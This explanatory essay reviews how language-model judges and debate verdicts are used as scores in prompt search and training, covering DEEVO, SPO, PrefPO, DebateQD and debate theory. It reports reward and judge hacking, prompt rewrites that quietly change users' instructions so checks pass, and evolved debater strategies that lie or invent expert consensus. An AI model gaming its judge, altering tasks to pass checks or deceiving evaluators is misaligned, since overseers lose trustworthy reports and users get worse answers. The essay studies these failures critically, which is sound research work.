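# Can a language model's debate verdicts replace ground truth and human evaluation in optimisation loops?

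## What does it mean to use a model's own judgement as the objective?

Developers improve language models and their prompts with optimisation loops, which repeatedly generate candidates, score them, and use the scores to generate higher-scoring ones. The scores have usually come from an answer key or from people. Some methods now take them from a language model instead, often the one that wrote the candidates, and some have models debate the candidates before the verdict.

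A shop might answer its customers with a language model that works from a prompt, a page of instructions on tone, refunds and when to pass a complaint to a person. The shop wants a better prompt and has thousands of old customer messages, but nobody has marked which replies to them were right. So a program takes two versions of the prompt and has the model answer the same message under each. A language model compares the two replies, perhaps after some rounds of argument, and picks a winner. Another call to the model writes a new prompt that keeps the winning prompt's strengths and adds what worked in the losing one, and the cycle repeats. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of roughly this kind, called DEEVO.

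After fifty rounds, the shop has a prompt that wins most of its comparisons. It still doesn't know whether customers get better answers, because nothing outside the model checked the replies. The model's verdict is a proxy objective, meaning a score the loop maximises in place of what its designer wants.

### Where a score can come from

Ground truth is a check of correctness that is independent of any model's opinion, such as a reference answer or a unit test (a short program that runs code and compares its output with the expected output). Someone must write the answers or tests, but running each check then takes almost no further effort. However, these checks have limited coverage. Checking only the final number of a maths problem accepts solutions that reached it by bad reasoning, and for most writing no such check exists. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as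 Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of long research reports, whose quality depends on content coverage, factuality and the use of sources. Similarly, the shop could automatically test whether a reply states the right refund deadline, but could hardly test whether it calmed the customer down.

Human ratings can be used for more tasks but cost more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training assistants on people's preferences, typically needs tens of thousands of labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Training also copies raters' habits. The same group at Anthropic, an AI developer, found that crowdworkers on its earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions.

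A model can give a verdict on any task that somebody can describe in words. A judge is reference-free if it scores an output without seeing a correct answer, and single-pass if it does so in one call with no debate. These verdicts cost less than human ones, but the expense still matters because a training run may need several for every answer it samples. Xie and colleagues compared two judges in such a run. One had 8 billion parameters and wrote out its verdicts. The other had 1.7 billion, and a small trained classifier extracted its verdicts from the model's internal activations. The larger judge used 10.7 times as much judging time and produced the weaker model.

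A frozen model judge tends to make the same kind of mistake whenever it sees the same kind of text, whereas a tired human rater makes scattered mistakes. A loop that searches for high scores will therefore tend to find text that the judge overrates. Judge hacking is a rise in the judge's score that comes from exploiting its errors rather than from better outputs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this on maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where the reward from a weaker judge kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

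### Where debate and AI feedback came from

Debate began as a way to help a human judge questions too hard to assess directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debate can be short, because each agent attacks the other's weakest point and the judge has to follow only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify answers only to problems in the class NP, but the same judge watching optimal debaters could settle anything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger. Their one experiment used images instead of language.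 A classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater committed to their labels and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. They left open whether people would judge as well, and gave belief bias, the tendency to weigh an argument by what one already believes, as a reason for doubt. They also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and having people judge some of the same debates to check it.

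*Constitutional AI* is an early example of using AI feedback as a training reward. Bai and colleagues asked a model which of two replies to a harmful request was better according to one of 16 written principles. They combined 182,831 of these machine comparisons, all about harmlessness, with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained a preference model, a network that predicts which reply would win, on the combined data and used its score as the reward. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants and preferred the new one to those trained on human labels of harmfulness. People therefore still judged the result, even though a model had supplied part of the reward. This arrangement also revealed that assistants trained for too long became overly harsh, or padded their replies to most hostile prompts with stock reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

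The word "debate" now also refers to a second procedure. In judge-mediated debate, which descends from the 2018 proposal, a judge considers opposing arguments and its verdict decides the outcome. In multi-agent discussion, which most papers call multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, after which the majority answer wins. There is no judge, and no model is assigned to argue against an answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual version of this second procedure.

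The distinction matters because the best-known negative result concerns discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best discussion variant 73.8%, and a plain vote over the five opening answers, without discussion, 76.9%. They also proved that, for idealised agents that shift their beliefs towards their neighbours' answers, discussion does not change the expected belief in the correct answer. These results are a good reason to try voting before adding discussion, but they are weak evidence about a protocol in which a critic looks for the flaw and a judge rules on it.

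### The main kinds of loop

Best-of-N selection is the simplest method. The model writes N answers to a question, the judge scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model itself doesn't change. Prompt search, as in the shop example, also leaves the model unchanged but rewrites its instructions.

The other loops change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer against ground truth, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way but replaces the program with a language model. The reward may come from a preference model trained on AI labels, as in *Constitutional AI*, or directly from a language model acting as judge. Kenton and colleagues query their judge eight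 times on each answer and use the share of favourable votes as the reward. Many such runs use the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of answers to one question and rewards each based on how it compares with the others.

Preference training, whose standard form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a fixed set of answer pairs with the better answer marked. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. If a language model marked the pairs, it made all its errors before training began. In RLAIF, the model in training keeps producing new answers for the judge to score, so it has many more chances to find a judging error that raises its score.

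### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge has to accept or reject 100 answers for which somebody does hold the answer key.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 12 of 40, or 0.30. Discrimination, also known as Youden's J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or 0.60. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 0, and a perfect judge would score 1. The judge–truth gap is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy, here 66% minus 60%, or 6 percentage points.

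Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why discrimination is the figure to watch when the aim is to compare systems. If a share *x* of a system's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share

TPR · *x* + FPR · (1 − *x*),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. A true difference between two systems therefore reaches the observer multiplied by TPR − FPR. Raise the accuracy in the table from 60% to 70% and the acceptance rate moves from 66% to 72%, so ten real points look like six.

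The formula assumes that both rates stay fixed, but an optimisation loop may change them. If the wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge accepts 24 of the 40 instead of 12, the acceptance rate rises to 78%, even though the number of correct answers is still 60.

Matthews correlation and macro-F1 are also often used to summarise the same table. Matthews correlation is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and runs from −1 to 1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the correct answers and one for the wrong ones, each of which balances missed cases against false alarms. For this table, Matthews correlation is 0.62 and macro-F1 is 0.81. Kenton and colleagues chose Matthews correlation to track their judge because it uses all four cells and suffers less than plain accuracy when one class is rare. However, both measures depend on the share of answers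 that are correct. If the same judge saw a harder batch, with 10 correct answers in 100 and both rates unchanged, Matthews correlation would drop to about 0.38 and macro-F1 to 0.60, while discrimination would stay at 0.60. Since training changes the share of correct answers, some of the movement in either measure may come from that change rather than from the judge.

A single score can also hide whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested judges on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about citations and found that judges with similar F1 differed substantially in both false-positive and false-negative rates. In an optimisation loop, a lenient judge would reinforce bad citations, and a strict one would withhold reward from good ones.

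### Ranking, rewarding and certifying

Researchers can use a model's verdicts to rank candidates during a search, to supply the reward for training, or to certify that the finished system is better than the one it replaces. Papers often show that a judge works well for one of these purposes and then use it for another.

Ranking is the least demanding use of a judge, since the judge only has to put the candidates at hand in roughly the right order. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, scored 113 reward models (networks that output a number for an answer) on a benchmark of known better and worse answers, then used each to pick the best of 16 candidates on other tasks. The benchmark score and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87. Benchmark scores predicted results less well when reward models were used for training. In training runs with 17 reward models, those scoring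 anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced much the same result, and high-scoring ones often failed to help if they were built from a different model lineage than the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top reward models on an earlier benchmark, higher scores went with worse results after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an accurate judge can still provide a poor training signal, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training needs distance between them. A judge might order every pair correctly and yet give nearly equal scores to all the answers the model is likely to write. Best-of-N would work perfectly with such a judge, but training would make little progress because the gradient would be close to zero. They prove that the time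 needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards, and that training can therefore be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one. Part of the proof covers only a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it.

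Language-model judges show the same split. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark medical and scientific answers either true or false on each criterion or on a scale from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, the scale lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings, but training on its scores produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. They attribute this to true-or-false marks leaving many answers in a group tied, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer ties. The trained models were small (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters), most of the gains were under 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the marks treated as correct came from a vote of three larger models. I would not rely on the size of the effect, but its direction fits the theory.

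Certifying, by contrast, requires the judge's score to mean the same thing after the loop as before it. Reusing the judge that supplied the reward cannot establish this, because a habit that fools the judge in training will fool it on new questions too. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports a reward that rises on held-out examples as well as on training ones, which is fair evidence that the model did not merely memorise its training prompts. But the same judge scored both sets, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of the judge's agreement with people or with other judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) instead measured accuracy against correct answers. It found no detectable gain on held-out questions across 12 settings in which small models trained against frozen judges that had no reference answers, although the same recipe did improve one of the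 models when correct answers supplied the reward.

Certification needs held-out ground truth that neither the judge nor the optimiser sees and that is used only to audit the loop. For the shop, this could be a few hundred customer messages with replies that experienced staff have marked against the refund policy. If a judge must do the certifying, its track record should be on the exact claim being certified. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judge variants with human verdicts on agents that operate phones. A judge's F1 best predicted whether it would rank the agents correctly, while its balanced accuracy (discrimination rescaled to run from 0 to 1) best predicted how closely it would estimate their success rates.

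## How can debate replace labels in a search for better prompts, and how well does it work?

A program that searches for better prompts needs a way to tell which of two prompts is better. With labels, it can run both on a few hundred examples and count the correct answers. DEEVO, a method by Nair and colleagues, uses debate instead of labels. Two model debaters argue over a pair of outputs, and DEEVO converts the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. Its main test was ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations from clothing retail. As in the shop's problem, the assistant has to give customers what they want within the company's rules.

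### One generation of DEEVO

A run starts with ten randomly generated prompts, each with a rating of 1000, and repeats the following steps for five generations.

1. The program pairs the prompts at random.
2. For each pair it draws one input, and the model answers that input under both prompts.
3. Two debaters, each with orders to stay loyal to one of the answers, make opening statements and then rebut each other for three rounds.
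4. A judge reads the transcript and names the better answer. The prompt behind that answer wins, and the program updates both ratings.
5. In a step called crossover, the model uses the transcript to combine the two prompts into a child prompt.
6. With probability 0.4, another call mutates the child by adding, changing, removing or reordering instructions.
7. The program reserves some places in the next generation for children and fills the rest with the highest-rated prompts. Without reserved places, a child that enters at 1000 could lose out to older prompts whose ratings had already climbed.

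After the last generation, the program returns the prompt with the highest rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role in the main experiments.

Nair and colleagues print one of the ABCD debates, about a customer's question on a shirt. One debater defends an open-ended reply and the other defends a reply in fixed sections. They argue mostly about format, and the later rounds repeat the opening statements in much the same words. The debaters could refer to the customer's profile but had no correct answer to cite, so the judge had to choose between two views of good service.

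### Why rising ratings prove little

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. Before a debate, a prompt with rating *r* that faces an opponent with rating *q* has an expected score of

*e* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*q* − *r*)/400)).

Its actual score *s* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and its new rating is

*r* + K(*s* − *e*),

where K sets how far one result can move a rating. Nair and colleagues give no value for K, but 32 is common in chess. With K = 32, two new prompts at 1000 each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and moves to 1016, while the loser drops to 984. If the same two met again, the leader would have an expected score of 0.546. It would gain only 14.5 points by winning, but would lose 17.5 in an upset.

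On ABCD, both the average and the highest rating rose over the five generations, and Nair and colleagues took this as a sign that the prompts were improving. However, the ratings would also rise if the judge picked winners at random. After one round, ten prompts that started at 1000 would become five at 1016 and five at 984, and their five children would enter at 1000. Whether the search keeps the ten best of these fifteen or reserves five places for the children, it ends up with five at 1016 and five at 1000, an average of 1008. Each debate only moves points from the loser to the winner, so all fifteen prompts still average 1000, and the survivors average more because the search drops the losers. The highest rating would also rise, reaching about 1031 or 1032 after a second round of random verdicts in more than 99% of runs.

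The ratings also depend on very few debates. A prompt debates once per generation, so even one that survives from start to finish has five results, each on a single input. Suppose that a prompt truly wins 60% of its debates. The chance that it loses at least three of five is

0.4⁵ + 5 · 0.6 · 0.4⁴ + 10 · 0.6² · 0.4³ ≈ 0.32.

Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 65 debates. A whole run with ten prompts per generation uses 25 debates to choose the best of up to 35 prompts.

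Nair and colleagues compared the ratings with correct answers and found that the correctness of the final prompts' predictions had a correlation of 0.137 with average Elo and 0.156 with maximum Elo. Both correlations were statistically significant, but each explains only about 2% of the variance. They also measured the top-rated prompt's score on held-out questions from BBH-Navigate, where the model must decide whether a list of walking directions leads back to the starting point. The score rose with the rating over five generations. This is better evidence than the ratings alone because it uses an answer key. But the score and the rating both rose over time, and repeated rewriting might have improved the prompts regardless of the debate verdicts.

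### DEEVO's results

The most informative results are therefore the scores on labelled test questions. The comparison included PromptBreeder, an evolutionary method that scores prompts against labels, and self-supervised prompt optimisation (SPO), which uses neither labels nor debate. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues introduced SPO in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025).

| Method | ABCD accuracy | BBH-Navigate F1 |
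|---|---|---|
| Model called directly | 68.5% | 91.3 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 74.5% | 89.7 |
| PromptBreeder | 49.1% | 96.3 |
| SPO | 77.3% | 97.2 |
| DEEVO with a single-pass judge | 74.1% | not reported |
| DEEVO | 83.7% | 97.0 |

On ABCD, DEEVO beat SPO by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over three runs, which is a substantial gain for a method that used no correct answers. The baselines deserve some suspicion, though, because PromptBreeder, which had access to a measure of success, ended almost 20 points below the model with no optimisation. It may have suited the task poorly or been set up badly.

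Nair and colleagues label all the figures in the BBH-Navigate column as results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the scores for the direct call, step-by-step reasoning, PromptBreeder and SPO are identical to those that Xiang and colleagues had published for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from another company. Four exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the near tie between 97.0 and 97.2 may compare two methods on different models. It therefore cannot show whether debate helped.

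Nair and colleagues report that, on writing, role-play and humanities questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, DEEVO's outputs beat SPO's in 66.7% to 85% of comparisons. They beat the outputs of DEEVO with a single-pass judge in 80% to 95%. A language model also judged these comparisons. The researchers swapped the order of the outputs in half the trials, which controls for a judge that favours whichever comes first, but not for preferences shared by the judge in the loop and the judge in the test. One of the winning writing prompts asks for "strong hooks", vivid sensory details and memorable closing statements, and a judge might reward all of these whether or not a human reader would.

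### Was it the debate?

The key comparison for judging the value of debate is on ABCD, where the result was 83.7% with debate and 74.1% with a single-pass judge. The argument between the two debaters may not explain all of this 9.6-point difference, because changing the judge may have changed more than the accuracy of the verdict.

The crossover prompt in the paper's appendix takes the winning prompt, the losing prompt and the debate transcript. A single-pass judge produces no transcript, and Nair and colleagues do not explain what the model received instead. It may have received only the two prompts, marked as winner and loser, with no reasons for the verdict. If so, the version with debate could produce better child prompts even if both judges always picked the same winners, because its transcript contains eight statements about the strengths and weaknesses of the two outputs.

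Debate also used far more computation. In Nair and colleagues' published code, each debate verdict takes nine model calls (two opening statements, six rebuttals and one judgement), while the single-pass judge takes one. They report no run in which the single-pass judge used as much computation as debate. Nine single-pass votes on different inputs would take about as many calls and would reduce the noise described above. This would be a demanding control, since Choi, Zhu and Li found a plain vote more accurate than discussion.

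SPO's score also suggests that the single-pass version was a weak opponent. SPO has no debate either, yet it reached 77.3% on ABCD, about 3 points more than DEEVO's single-pass version. SPO compares prompts on three inputs and takes four votes, whereas DEEVO with a single-pass judge would take one vote on one input.

Three more runs could separate these explanations. One would pick the winner by debate but hide the transcript from crossover. Another would provide the transcript but pick the winner by nine single-pass votes. The most revealing would provide the transcript and pick the winner by coin toss. If that run came close to 83.7%, the debate would be useful as advice to the model that rewrites the prompts, and its verdict would hardly matter.

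*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) offers some evidence for this from a loop without debate. It replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in one role at a time. Upgrading the model that rewrote the prompts improved results by 11.5%, while upgrading the judge improved them by 6.1%. The judge also wrote the feedback for the rewriter, so the 6.1% does not measure the effect of better verdicts alone.

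Nair and colleagues themselves warn that a model judging without human feedback develops its own implicit criteria, so the search may drift away from what a business wants. They add that DEEVO has no robust stopping rule and could run indefinitely for marginal gains.

### Label-free search without debate

Several rival methods have a judge compare two prompts' outputs without debate. They differ mainly in how much evidence each comparison uses and in what the model that rewrites the prompts can read. The figures below come from their main experiments on tasks with right answers.

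| Method | Comparisons in a run | Inputs per comparison | What the rewriter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEVO | 25 | 1 | Both prompts and the debate transcript |
| SPO | 10 | 3 | The best prompt so far and its outputs |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | 30 | 25 | A leading prompt and a tip for varying it |
| PrefPO | 15 | up to 50 | The losing prompt and the judge's feedback |

SPO is the simplest method. It starts with a basic prompt and three questions. In each iteration, one call rewrites the best prompt so far, three calls answer the questions using the new prompt, and four calls compare the new answers with the old ones in random order. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the old one. The search cost an average of $0.15 per dataset, while five methods that used correct answers cost between $2.71 and $13.14. Xiang and colleagues report an average score across five benchmarks of 66.9 for SPO and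 66.6 for the best of those five methods. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in both cases.

That near tie is encouraging, but small differences in these experiments mean little. Two of the paper's tables report scores of 82.0 and 89.7 on BBH-Navigate for what their captions describe as the same combination of models. This could be a labelling error or variation between runs. Xiang and colleagues concede that shuffling the outputs does not remove all of the judge's biases, but argue that the remaining ones do not affect the overall trend, since the verdict is only a reference for the next round. This is hard to accept, because in their algorithm the verdict alone determines which prompt is kept, so one wrong verdict can permanently discard the best prompt.

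The Prompt Duel Optimizer, which Wu, Verma and colleagues presented in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), keeps a record of every pairing instead. It treats the search as a dueling bandit, a problem in which the goal is to find the best option in few comparisons, and the only way to learn about the options is to compare two at a time. It searches for the Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the largest number of others more than half the time.

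The program chooses which two prompts to compare using a method called Double Thompson Sampling. If prompt A has beaten prompt B *w* times and lost *l* times, the program represents its uncertainty about A's true win rate against B by a Beta(*w* + 1, *l* + 1) distribution. After 15 wins and 10 losses, for example, this gives an 84% chance that A's true win rate under this judge is above 50%. The program then shortlists the prompts that could still plausibly beat the most opponents. It draws a random win rate from each distribution and picks the shortlisted prompt that beats the most opponents in the draws. To pick the second prompt, it considers only opponents that the first has not already clearly beaten, draws again, and takes the one with the highest draw. Promising prompts therefore keep facing the opponents most likely to beat them, and the program uses few calls on comparisons whose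 outcome is already clear. Twice in a run, it replaces its ten worst prompts with variations on the best ones.

With Llama-3.3-70B in every role, this method scored highest among the label-free methods on 13 of 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the set of reasoning problems that includes Navigate. On a puzzle about seven people who keep swapping objects, it scored 0.641, against 0.543 for the next best method. On most of the other tasks, its lead was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. It scored lower than the model with no added prompt on two tasks, with 0.711 against 0.739 on a seven-object logic puzzle and 0.681 against 0.698 on spotting translation errors. These drops are also within or near the noise, but they show that a label-free search can pick a prompt no better than the starting point, which a user without labels would have no way to detect.

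Wu and colleagues also ran the search on open-ended questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of real web queries with human-written answers. The same Llama model guided the search and scored the final answers, but was given a reference answer for the scoring. To test whether Llama's scores favoured its own selections, they had four other models rescore ten prompts from their method and ten from SPO on one type of question. All four scored their method higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 under Llama. Ten human raters also compared outputs on 20 examples where Llama's scores had differed, and agreed with Llama 87% of the time on average. The human sample is tiny, but these results had more outside checking than DEEVO's.

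Wu and colleagues found that comparing outputs in pairs picked better prompts than scoring them one at a time in seven of eight tests. This advantage may not carry over to training, where judge hacking began sooner with pairwise judging than with individual scoring in some experiments.

PrefPO uses more inputs in each comparison. It draws two prompts from a growing pool and shows the judge the answers they produce on the whole training set. The judge does not see the prompts themselves, so a prompt cannot win just because its instructions sound good. The judge picks a winner and writes feedback, which a second model uses to rewrite the losing prompt. Singhal and colleagues also tried using Elo ratings to choose which prompts to compare. This version scored 81.1% on an instruction-following test, against 82.4% for choosing at random. They suspect that a rating updated after a single vote carries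 too little information to rank prompts. DEEVO's ratings have the same weakness, since each update also depends on one verdict.

### What labels still add

More comparisons reduce the noise in a ranking, but if the judge consistently prefers the wrong answers, they only make the search settle more firmly on the wrong prompt. Wu and colleagues measured this by replacing their judge with an oracle that always picked the prompt with the higher true accuracy. With the oracle, the search found the best of 20 prompts by the fourth round. With Llama as the judge, it settled near second place on the object-swapping task. On a task about recognising geometric shapes, the prompt it chose stayed between sixth and eighth place however long the search ran.

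The judge's own ability explains most of this. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama picked the correct one 89% of the time on the object-swapping task but only 59% of the time on the shapes task, where guessing would score 50%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the figure for shapes rose to 87%, and the search then found better prompts. When both prompts gave the same answer, the judge compared their reasoning. Those verdicts were less reliable, and in further tests on six tasks the search generally improved when a win on reasoning counted for less than a win on the answer.

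Labels could also be used only at the end, to choose the final prompt. Wu and colleagues took the candidates from the same searches and chose the final prompt by its accuracy on labelled development questions rather than by its record in duels. Test accuracy rose from 0.598 to 0.712 on the shapes task, and from 0.942 to 0.979 on a puzzle about chains of liars, where the judge was already good. So on shapes, the label-free search had produced much better prompts than the one it chose. The shop could do the same with a few hundred marked replies, as long as it kept a separate set for the final audit.

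Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with and without labels more directly, on nine BBH tasks. Average accuracy was 0.875 when the judge saw the correct answers and 0.839 when it didn't, which is slightly above the 0.829 of the worked-example prompts that come with the dataset. However, the unlabelled runs still seem to have used labelled validation questions to pick the best prompt at the end, so a fully label-free version might do worse.

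The average loss of 3.6 points comes almost entirely from three tasks. Without labels, accuracy fell from 0.818 to 0.677 on resolving ambiguous pronouns, from 0.915 to 0.807 on geometric shapes, and from 0.859 to 0.774 on film recommendations. On the other six tasks, the two versions of PrefPO scored within about 1.5 points of each other, and the unlabelled version was slightly ahead on three. For the pronoun task, Singhal and colleagues also varied the number of training questions from 5 to 50. The labelled version improved with more questions, but the unlabelled one stayed flat, probably because the judge could not identify the right answers.

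Debate is more likely to replace labels successfully when the judge can solve the task itself, but this is not guaranteed. GPT-5, the judge in these runs, scored 0.720 on the pronoun task when it answered directly, compared with 0.980 and 1.000 on two logic tasks where removing the labels did no harm. But removing them also did no harm on questions about causation, where GPT-5 scored 0.706. It scored 0.820 on both geometric shapes and translation errors, yet removing the labels hurt results only on shapes. A team would therefore need some labelled examples to check whether debate can replace labels on its own task.

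### Prompts that game the criteria

A rewritten prompt can also score higher because it changes the task. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking and studied it on 148 instructions that GPT-4o did not always follow. A typical instruction asks for a text with certain countable features, which a program can check. They wanted to rewrite each instruction so that the model's output would always pass. An honest rewrite might make the requirements clearer, but some rewrites turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65", lowered a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the original had allowed. The output then passed by a safe margin, but the instruction was no longer the one the user had given.

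PrefPO was compared with TextGrad, in which a model critiques an output and another call revises the prompt in response. TextGrad's final prompts passed all of 20 runs on 84.5% of the instructions and PrefPO's on 82.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, a model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks, compared with 37% of PrefPO's. Asking PrefPO to make only minimal changes reduced the share flagged to 31%, but its pass rate fell to 75.7%.

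The same judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised instructions. If it wrongly flagged clean prompts at that rate throughout and caught every real hack, the true figures would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. No human checked the flags, so these assumptions are untested. False alarms alone can't easily explain such a large gap between the methods, but they may be more common for long, elaborate prompts, and TextGrad's prompts grew to almost 15 times their original length, compared with nearly five times for PrefPO's.

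Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because it always revises the losing prompt in a pool, so changes are less likely to accumulate than when a method keeps revising the same prompt. This argument doesn't obviously apply to DEEVO, which builds each child from prompts that may themselves be children, and Nair and colleagues did not test for hacking. Even with PrefPO, more than a third of the rewritten instructions looked like hacks. The programmatic checks could not catch them because the altered outputs met the stated criteria.

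### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

DEEVO rewards a prompt when a debater successfully defends its output. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares a search that selects for winning debates with one that selects for correct verdicts. Its system, DebateQD, evolves instructions for debaters rather than for assistants. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A third copy, which cannot see the story, picks the more convincing answer. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

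The search begins with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Each family evolves separately for 20 generations and loses the lower-rated half of its strategies each time, except for inept persuasion, a control that keeps its worst strategies instead. In every match, each strategy argues for both the right answer and the wrong one, and speaks both first and second. The program adds up the probabilities that the judge assigns to each side. This gives a much steadier rating than DEEVO's single verdict.

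In the persuasion runs, a strategy's rating rose when it won, whether or not its answer was correct. In the truth runs, two strategies formed a team whose rating rose when the judge chose the correct answer, so these runs needed labels. The truth runs also evolved teams instead of individuals and gave different instructions to the model that wrote new strategies. Differences in results may therefore not come from the objective alone, although Reedi and colleagues describe it as the only change.

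The main measure was the generalisation gap, or training accuracy minus test accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter model and only three training questions, selecting for truth gave a gap of 11.67 percentage points and selecting for persuasion gave −2.27, a difference of 13.94 points. Selecting for persuasion gave the lower gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and question count. Its advantage shrank as the number of questions grew. With 100 questions, it was 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model, while selecting for truth gave the lower gap for the 32-billion-parameter model.

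A small gap between training and test accuracy is less impressive than it may sound, because the persuasion runs never used the correct answers and so had no direct way to overfit to them, whereas selecting on three labelled questions makes overfitting more likely. Accuracy on new questions matters more to a user, and Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on this measure, even though truth often had the higher training accuracy. That is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but it comes from one model family on one reading task, and the differences were largest where labels were scarcest.

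Reedi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions, far above DEEVO's 0.137 and 0.156. Better measurement could explain part of the difference. The inept strategies, which the program deliberately kept bad, probably explain another part. Including a group that does badly on both measures widens the range of scores and raises the correlation, without showing that the ratings can rank the good strategies. They report the correlation only for the 7-billion-parameter model with ten questions.

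In a longer run with 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. The deceptive strategies began as simple commands such as "You lie" and "You invent data". A later version printed in the paper instructs the debater to pose as the leading expert on the topic and cite an overwhelming consensus. The judge could not see the story, so it could not check such claims. Reedi and colleagues conclude that selection for persuasion should not be used alone and propose combining it with selection for truth where labels exist.

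## When does a debate give a more accurate verdict than a single judge?

In theory, a debater's opponent should expose the kind of invented evidence that DebateQD's deceptive strategies relied on. Researchers can test this without optimising anything. They take a fixed set of outputs whose correctness they know, have a judge accept or reject each one with and without a debate, and count the errors.

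### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Suppose debater A answers a question too large for the judge to check, such as what a program with a million steps will print. A splits the computation into ten parts and states the result of each. If A's answer is false, at least one of those results must be false too. Debater B only has to point to one false result, which A must then defend by splitting that part into ten in the same way. After six rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

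This only works if B can tell which part is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the case where B can't, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A can choose a split in which exactly one result is wrong and neither debater could feasibly find it. The paper's example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Fast tests can show B that the number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its divisors. To find the false claim, B would have to factor the number, and a guess would miss 99% of the time. After a wrong guess, the judge would check a true claim and side with A.

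In prover-estimator debate, B no longer has to say which part is false. A splits the problem as before, and B gives each part a probability of being correct. In the example, B could give every range 99%, which implies that about one of the hundred claims is false. A gains only by showing that an estimate is inaccurate, which is hard because A cannot tell the false claim from the true ones either. The proof covers recursive debates over formally defined problems. It offers little guidance on how well debates between language models will work, because those usually consist of a few short speeches.

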